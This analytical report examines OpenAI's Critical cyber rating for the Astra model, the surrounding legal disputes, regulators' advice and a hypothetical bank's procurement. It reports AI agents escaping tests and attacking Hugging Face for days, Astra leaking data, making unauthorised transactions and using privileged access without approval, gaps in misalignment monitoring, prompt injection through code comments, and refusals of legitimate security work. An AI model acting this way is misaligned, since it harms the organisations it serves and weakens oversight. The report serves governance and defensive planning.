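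The legal framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The halt clause matters most before a release, as it did for Astra in August. If OpenAI had kept developing Astra at full speed then, it could have broken the Preparedness Framework without clearly breaking the document California requires it to follow.

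OpenAI names only the new document as its framework under California's act. It describes the older Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. A prosecutor would still have some basis for arguing that the halt clause is binding, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it approves releases.

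The Attorney General could also act under the ban on misleading statements if OpenAI told the public that it would halt but never meant to, or later claimed falsely that it had obeyed the clause. That would be hard to prove, because a company can break a promise it made honestly, and OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not quote the clause.

The halt clause, the strongest consequence of OpenAI's most dangerous tier, therefore probably remained voluntary, even though OpenAI gave legal force to the tier's definition.

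### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over California's act began within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments. The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework; the Frontier Governance Framework did not exist yet.

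The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that the model's High cyber rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

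The framework's table of duties supports the Midas Project's reading, while the explanation beside it supports OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading also fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to do harm on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode considered the documents unambiguous and accused OpenAI of reinterpreting its plan instead of following or updating it.

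Even under OpenAI's interpretation, the evidence about autonomy was weak. The company told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

OpenAI also handled the two abilities inconsistently. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but it omitted safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied them. This inconsistency supports the Midas Project's case better than the wording of the table does, though OpenAI had not promised to treat every ability the same way.

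California's act excuses reasonable, good-faith mistakes in what a developer says about its compliance, but it has no such exception for failing to comply. If a court preferred the other interpretation, OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely believed its own.

No court has decided the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears to have taken no public action on the complaint since. The Midas Project's founder had called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little of a company, only that it choose a safety plan, be honest about it and stick to it.

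The Hugging Face break-in revived the argument in July. The founder told Nolan that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had operated independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were. The break-in makes OpenAI's defence much harder to use for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part and was rated High, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

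The same complaint would be harder to bring now, because the Frontier Governance Framework omits both the disputed table and the explanation beside it. OpenAI removed an ambiguity from its legal commitments by leaving out the specific duty.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in California's first major case over the break-in, after opening an investigation and serving a subpoena. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit makes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, and the case does not rest on whether OpenAI chose the right tier.

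The complaint says that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these cases were cyberattacks.

The older laws have some advantages for the state. Bonta is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The state can also describe the break-in as harmful without showing that it met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. But the suit seeks only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

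OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July. That may bear on what a court should order, but it is a weak answer to the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements misled the public. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

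### Who should set the tiers

California is considering relying less on companies' own policies. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that Newsom then ordered officials to speed up work on both laws and asked experts to consider further changes, including outside verification of companies' frameworks and a definition of critical incidents that would cover the Hugging Face break-in.

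The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company failed to contain a dangerous model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have 48 hours to report critical incidents. None of this is law, and legislators can't propose new bills until they return on 7 December.

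An independent auditor could check whether OpenAI tested Astra properly and followed its framework, but would still have to apply OpenAI's definition of Critical. Only a standard set by the state could define "many hardened systems" or attach a fixed duty to it.

Auditors can also become too close to the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The experts therefore suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to companies and that the state be able to revoke an auditor's licence. Assigning auditors would improve on the current system, in which a developer decides who tests its model and when.

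The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that leaders of the largest AI companies signed a joint statement with President Trump promising "robust internal controls". The year before, Trump had signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the act's duties or replace them with national ones.

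Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for binding rules, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. Under these rules, a company could no longer decide alone that its safeguards were good enough. White House adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term refers to companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, often by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't afford.

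The objection is serious. Anthropic can pay for evaluators and long risk assessments much more easily than a start-up can, and a government writing a cyber threshold would probably ask the leading laboratories for help. Those laboratories could favour tests that suit their own models or rules that burden developers of open-weight models.

But capture is also a problem with the present system, in which the largest companies write the scale, apply it and decide the consequences of each rating. Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms, as California did by limiting its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They can also have a public body write the tests, as Britain has done with AISI.

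## Procurement, use rules and board reporting in organisations that use the models

OpenAI's Critical rating creates duties for OpenAI, and California and the EU impose legal duties on developers. A company that buys access to Astra takes on none of these duties, but it faces two risks. Astra might do something harmful while working for the company, such as leaking data or breaking a system. Attackers might also get hold of an equally capable model and use it against the company, which is a risk even if the company doesn't buy Astra.

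### What a Critical rating changes for a customer

OpenAI rates a model's ability with the safeguards off. Attackers would have roughly that ability if they stole Astra's files, found a very good jailbreak or downloaded an equally capable open-weight model. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level during 2027. A Critical rating is therefore an early warning for every organisation, even those that don't use AI.

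The risk of using Astra depends on how the model behaves and what the customer gives it access to, so its cyber rating is a poor guide to that risk. OpenAI tested several models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. Under the standard instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%. OpenAI gives Sol a lower rating, High, so a customer that chose Sol for that reason would, on this evidence, have chosen the model more likely to cause unintended outcomes.

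Astra still made mistakes that would worry a bank. It leaked data in 4.5% of the tests for that problem and made unauthorised transactions in 4.3%. The instructions to ask for approval did not reduce its leaks, since the rate without them was 4.3%. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke errors, so these rates are not forecasts for ordinary work. The comparison with Sol may not hold for other kinds of work, since Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks.

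### What regulators ask for

A regulator could base a purchasing rule on a tier, for example by barring Critical models from payment systems. British financial regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have concentrated instead on the security of the firms they supervise. The *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*, published in May 2026, says it is not meant to introduce new expectations, and it doesn't mention High, Critical or any other tier set by a developer.

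The Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury judged that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, and worked faster and at lower cost. They want boards to understand the risk and firms to fix more flaws more quickly, with automation where appropriate. They also want firms to keep track of the outside software they depend on, including open-source code, and to consider whether they have appropriate insurance.

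The FCA followed this with a review of how firms were using and testing the models, published on 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that firms benefited less from the model itself than from the "harness", meaning the tools, data, controls and working environment around it. Two banks with the same model could therefore get very different results. The Bank of England also published advice on harnesses on 2 September. Neither the review nor the advice created new rules.

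The FCA also suggested questions for firms to ask themselves (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A bank can answer them without knowing any model's rating. Firms should work out which step would hold them up if models found many more flaws: confirming the flaws, or writing, testing or installing fixes. They should also consider whether they can rank flaws by how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could combine several flaws, and which services would suffer.

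In November, the FCA, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority proposed guidance on cyber risk. The consultation closes on 26 February 2027, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the proposals as "technology-agnostic" and as clarifying existing requirements. The regulators propose to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework as a key benchmark. Supervisors would also use the guidance when judging whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms.

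The NCSC's framework may therefore matter more to a bank's managers than OpenAI's does. A manager who avoided every model rated Critical but left old systems exposed would struggle to justify their decisions after a breach.

Other regulators rely on general security advice. Natalie Black of Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, told operators of essential services to follow the NCSC's advice on frontier AI and said Ofcom would check their progress. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends automated security testing at every stage of procurement, development and deployment. Such testing is more useful to a buyer than a risk tier because the buyer can test the product with the buyer's own settings and connections.

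In *AI cyber threats*, their open letter to business leaders, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) urge companies to embed the requirements of Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. This is closer to a purchasing rule. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic protections against common attacks. It covers the supplier's security, whatever AI model the supplier uses.

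The letter also recommends considering how cyber insurance could support recovery, and notes that small organisations with the certificate can get free cover. Insurers have good reason to care about basic security, since a bank that patches slowly is exposed to attackers who use models, whether or not it uses one itself. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk restricts buyers much more severely, but it arose from a dispute over military uses rather than from a cyber rating.

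### OpenAI's rules for customers

OpenAI uses the tiers in its rules for customers. Its guide *Cybersecurity checks*, for organisations that connect their software to its models through an *API* (a programming interface), describes extra automated checks for API models rated High or Critical. OpenAI describes the same checks for both tiers, so a customer moving from a High model to a Critical one may notice little difference in the checks.

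If the checks find enough suspicious activity, OpenAI can suspend access to the model for seven days, unless the customer persuades it to lift the suspension sooner. Customers can label each request with an identifier for the person who made it, which lets OpenAI suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one programmer's security test could cut off everyone else's access.

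Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data, which appeals to a bank that wants to keep its code secret. OpenAI runs extra checks on these customers' individual requests and may interrupt an answer partway through. It also can't always explain in detail why it paused or stopped a task. The bank would have to weigh the secrecy of its code against its ability to investigate what went wrong.

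According to OpenAI, individuals who want access to Daybreak, its scheme for vetted defenders, need a paid plan, an identity check, extra account security and a physical security key. OpenAI offers the scheme only in some regions and rejects applicants whose checks show they are under 18. Organisations go through a separate process.

These precautions make stolen accounts less dangerous, but they can also lock out honest users. Someone who loses every way of signing in must wait 48 hours to recover the account, even with a recovery key, which is a long time during an attack. OpenAI also removed some individual users' access because of an error in its verification system, and asked them to reapply without guaranteeing approval. A company's security team shouldn't depend on one employee's personal access.

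Ordinary customers can still use Astra to review code and repair flaws, but it refuses more advanced requests such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. Fortune gives an example in which Astra may misclassify even a request to find and fix a flaw as an attack.

Daybreak Blue, the lower of the scheme's two main levels, offers less help with this than Astra's system card suggested. In the card's tests, Blue made Astra far more willing to write proof-of-concept exploits. But as of November 2026, OpenAI keeps Astra's standard safeguards in place for Blue users. They can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both rated High, but need the higher level, Daybreak Red, to get fewer from Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend fewer refusals on Astra to Blue.

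This may be the largest practical difference customers notice between OpenAI's High and Critical models. A bank's security team with Blue access might get more help from the weaker model, because the stronger one refuses more often. But the division between Blue and Red may not depend on the rating alone, since users also need Red access to get fewer refusals from another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Agents in live systems

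An Astra agent updating the server that receives the hospital's referral letters could turn off the upload program, begin installing a new version and then do something that OpenAI's monitor flags as unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, a member of staff may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. If the hospital uses the API, the conversation ends permanently, and the upload program stays off until someone repairs it.

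The hospital should therefore plan for the agent to stop at any point. It could install the new version on a second server and switch over only when the update is complete, or keep a tested way to restore the old version. Staff also need to be able to finish the update without Astra. Otherwise a false alarm about a cyberattack could cause the same kind of disruption as a real one.

The choice of interface also affects how well OpenAI can contain a real problem. OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in the Chat Completions interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. OpenAI also can't automatically pause API requests that keep no record of the wider conversation. A customer who chose such requests to avoid interruptions would lose the automatic pause when it was needed. Business customers can have OpenAI send alerts to their own security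 software, but somebody has to be on duty to act on them.

Even where the monitor can stop an agent, it may react too late because it works alongside the agent. After models broke out of their tests in the summer, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called for real-time oversight and warned that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough. OpenAI similarly advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to check each action before the agent carries it out, block anything outside the agreed task, and have a person approve unclear or high-risk changes. It also says the agent should do nothing if the checking system fails.

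Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is unrealistic to expect a human to check everything AI agents do, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). An agent may take thousands of small steps in a night, and an employee who has to approve them all will soon stop reading them.

Whitehouse and Breeden can both be right if software checks the routine actions and people approve only those that could do serious or lasting damage. An agent could read a log file unsupervised but need permission to delete one. The software limits have to be separate from the model, so that they still hold if the agent wrongly concludes that it has permission. In OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated programs broader permissions than a task needed.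 OpenAI found few serious cases, but this behaviour is a good reason never to let the agent control its own permissions.

### Advice to boards

Kendall and Jarvis sent their letter on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They cited AISI's tests of the model rather than a developer's rating, and Anthropic's main safety policy had no cyber tier to cite. They told boards that had not recently discussed cyber risk to do so at their next meeting and regularly afterwards. They also wanted companies to rehearse their response to a major incident and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks.

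In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would transform cyber risk in months rather than years. They told leaders that having security controls was not enough and that they must be confident the controls would work in a real incident. A board that receives a list of the company's defences should therefore ask when someone last tested them by trying to break through.

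The agencies asked leaders to disconnect systems that don't need outside access, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten control over who can log in, and prepare for breaches. They also urged organisations to use AI for defence. Their statement doesn't name any developer's tier either.

In December, after AISI reported that both Astra models had broken into its hardened test network, the NCSC's Peter Haigh told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, according to Help Net Security. Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws in internet-connected systems within hours, not days. He says they should replace or take offline any such system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that attackers may already be inside.

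Almost all of this was standard security advice before the new models appeared, and a board could fairly complain that officials keep repeating it in stronger language. Haigh acknowledged that the advice was familiar, writing that the new element was "the urgency", Infosecurity Magazine reports. The demand to patch within hours, however, is a real change for a company that installs updates once a month. Speed matters because, according to A&O Shearman, attackers can use frontier models to turn a newly published fix into a working exploit within hours.

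Boards also need to hear about the risks of patching quickly. The Bank of England expects financial firms to need more frequent software updates and warns that these can disrupt services. If a bank rushes out a bad fix, customers may be unable to pay for anything, even without an attack. The board therefore has to decide in advance which systems to patch immediately, which to disconnect while staff test the fix, and how much disruption it will accept, rather than leave those choices to the staff on duty.

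Directors also need enough expertise to make these decisions. ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* reports that the regulators' November proposals would have boards ensure they collectively know enough to take responsibility for cyber strategy. A useful test is whether any director could explain why a model's Critical rating affects the bank even if the bank doesn't use that model.

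### What investors would need to know

A Critical rating matters to investors because it could raise or lower an AI developer's earnings. The Bank of England warned in July that doubts about AI companies' future earnings could affect share prices and the companies' ability to sustain their debts, according to Cyprus Mail. A Critical rating may attract customers who want the most capable model, but it may also bring delays and expense. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and added costly monitoring, and customers may leave if the model's safeguards block too much legitimate work.

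If a securities filing gave only a model's tier, investors couldn't tell whether a model rated Critical was likely to make or lose money for the company. They would also need to know how much revenue depends on models at that tier, what the safeguards cost, what would make the company pause training or withdraw a model, and whether the company has written the standards its framework requires.

### A hypothetical bank

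Suppose a British bank with 300 programmers is considering using GPT-6 Astra to review the code that handles payments, looking for security flaws and suggesting repairs. The bank, its figures and its decisions are invented.

The bank would start by asking for evidence:

| What the bank needs to know | Evidence it would request | What is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra find flaws in code like the bank's? | A trial on old private code whose flaws the bank has since fixed | OpenAI's results for finding, analysing and patching flaws |
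| Does it stay within its task? | AISI's full results on supply-chain attacks, and a trial with the bank's own tools | Unintended outcomes in 3.0% of OpenAI's workplace tests |
| Can text hidden in the code mislead it? | Results for code review in particular | Tests by Gray Swan, an outside firm |
| How often will OpenAI stop legitimate work? | The rate for customers who review code | OpenAI expects its API cyber checks to affect a small portion of traffic |
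| Can OpenAI keep the code secret? | A recent independent security audit | A general description of OpenAI's security controls |

The trial on old code would be the most useful evidence. Because the code is private, Astra is unlikely to have seen its flaws in training, and the bank already knows the right answers. Suppose the bank includes 60 old flaws and Astra finds them all. If the results are independent, the true rate of missed flaws could still be as high as

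1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

at 95% confidence. The bank should also include code with no known flaws, to count false alarms.

The question about hidden text is about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. An attacker might use a comment in an open-source library to instruct Astra to ignore a flaw or send the bank's code elsewhere. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan tested this with 1,810 attacks across coding and other computer tasks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra's rate is much lower, but it is still too high for a bank to let the model read untrusted code while it can also send data out.

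The bank would therefore withhold the permissions that would let a misled model cause a serious incident. Astra could still review a copy of the payments code, but it would have no access to live systems, customer records or the internet. It could propose changes but not approve them, and it could not alter its own permissions. Before handing over the copy, the bank would remove any passwords programmers had left in the code, since these are among the first things an intruder looks for.

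Most of the programmers wouldn't need Daybreak access. If the security team needed exploits to show which flaws mattered, a few named employees could apply for Blue access and use GPT-6 Sol for that work in a separate environment. This would keep the riskier permissions away from the other programmers.

The bank would then negotiate a contract. Maddox, Lee and Hirst, in *Preparing for Mythos and Enhanced AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, advise financial firms to strengthen their suppliers' duties to report flaws and incidents. The bank would want OpenAI to:

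- report quickly any breach that could expose the bank's code, and any serious flaw in the service
- give notice before it changes the model, its safeguards or how long it keeps data
- tell the bank if it changes the model's cyber rating, and why
- explain why it stopped a task, as far as the agreement on data allows, and review a mistaken suspension within hours
- provide regular independent security audits
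- let the bank leave without penalty if OpenAI or a government cuts off access

The last term matters to a British bank because the US order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models offline worldwide within hours. However, OpenAI is unlikely to promise uninterrupted service, because its safety case depends on being able to stop the model. The bank should therefore keep its existing code-review tools and set up its harness so it can switch to another model.

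The bank also has to check whether it can handle what Astra finds. Suppose Astra reports 80 possible flaws a week, but staff can check only 50. Of those, 40 are real, and programmers can fix 20. After ten weeks the bank would have 300 unchecked reports and 200 confirmed flaws without a fix. Anyone who stole these records would have a list of the bank's weaknesses. The bank would do better to have Astra review less code at a time and to guard the reports as closely as passwords.

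Its board might then receive this half-page:

> Management asks the board to approve a three-month trial of GPT-6 Astra to find security flaws in a copy of the payments code. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability Critical, its highest tier, based on the model without safeguards. In the trial, Astra will have no access to live systems, customer data, passwords or the internet, and a programmer will approve every change. The most likely problems are a leak of source code, a bad repair that the programmer misses, and delays when OpenAI stops a task. The bank faces a separate risk from attackers whether or not the board approves the trial. The NCSC expects freely downloadable models of similar ability during 2027. It advises installing urgent fixes on internet-connected systems within hours, and the bank takes four days. Management will bring a costed plan to the next meeting. It will end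 the trial if Astra gets outside its test environment or OpenAI reports a breach affecting the bank's code, and will pause new reviews if more than 50 confirmed flaws are waiting for a fix. The next report will cover flaws found and fixed, false alarms, tasks stopped, and time taken to install urgent fixes.

The tier takes up two sentences of this paper. The four-day delay deserves more of the board's attention, because the bank would have that problem even if it rejected Astra.

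### Whether the tier helps a buyer

A buyer could reasonably object that OpenAI's Critical rating applies to Astra without safeguards, while the bank would get it with them. In the versions ordinary customers receive, Astra is slightly less likely to comply with requests for proof-of-concept exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated High. A purchasing rule that banned Critical models would exclude Astra but allow Sol, which also misbehaved more often in the workplace tests.

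Such a rule would work even worse across several developers. For instance, it would allow Gemini 4 Carbon just because Google uses a different scale.

The rating still has some use for a buyer, even though the objection is right that tiers are a poor measure of product safety. It indicates how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, and therefore how much the buyer should rely on its own limits. An intruder who jailbroke Astra inside the bank's network could gain a very capable assistant, whereas a jailbreak of a weak model might only embarrass the bank. This is a good reason to cut off Astra's access to live systems even if its default version almost never writes exploits.

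The FCA's approach to AI also supports using the rating as one piece of evidence among several. QA Financial quotes Towers, an FCA official, as defining an AI system to include the model, the setting in which a firm uses it, human oversight, testing methods, and controls on inputs and outputs. OpenAI's tier covers part of the first item, the model. The bank has to assess the rest itself, as it would for a model with no rating.
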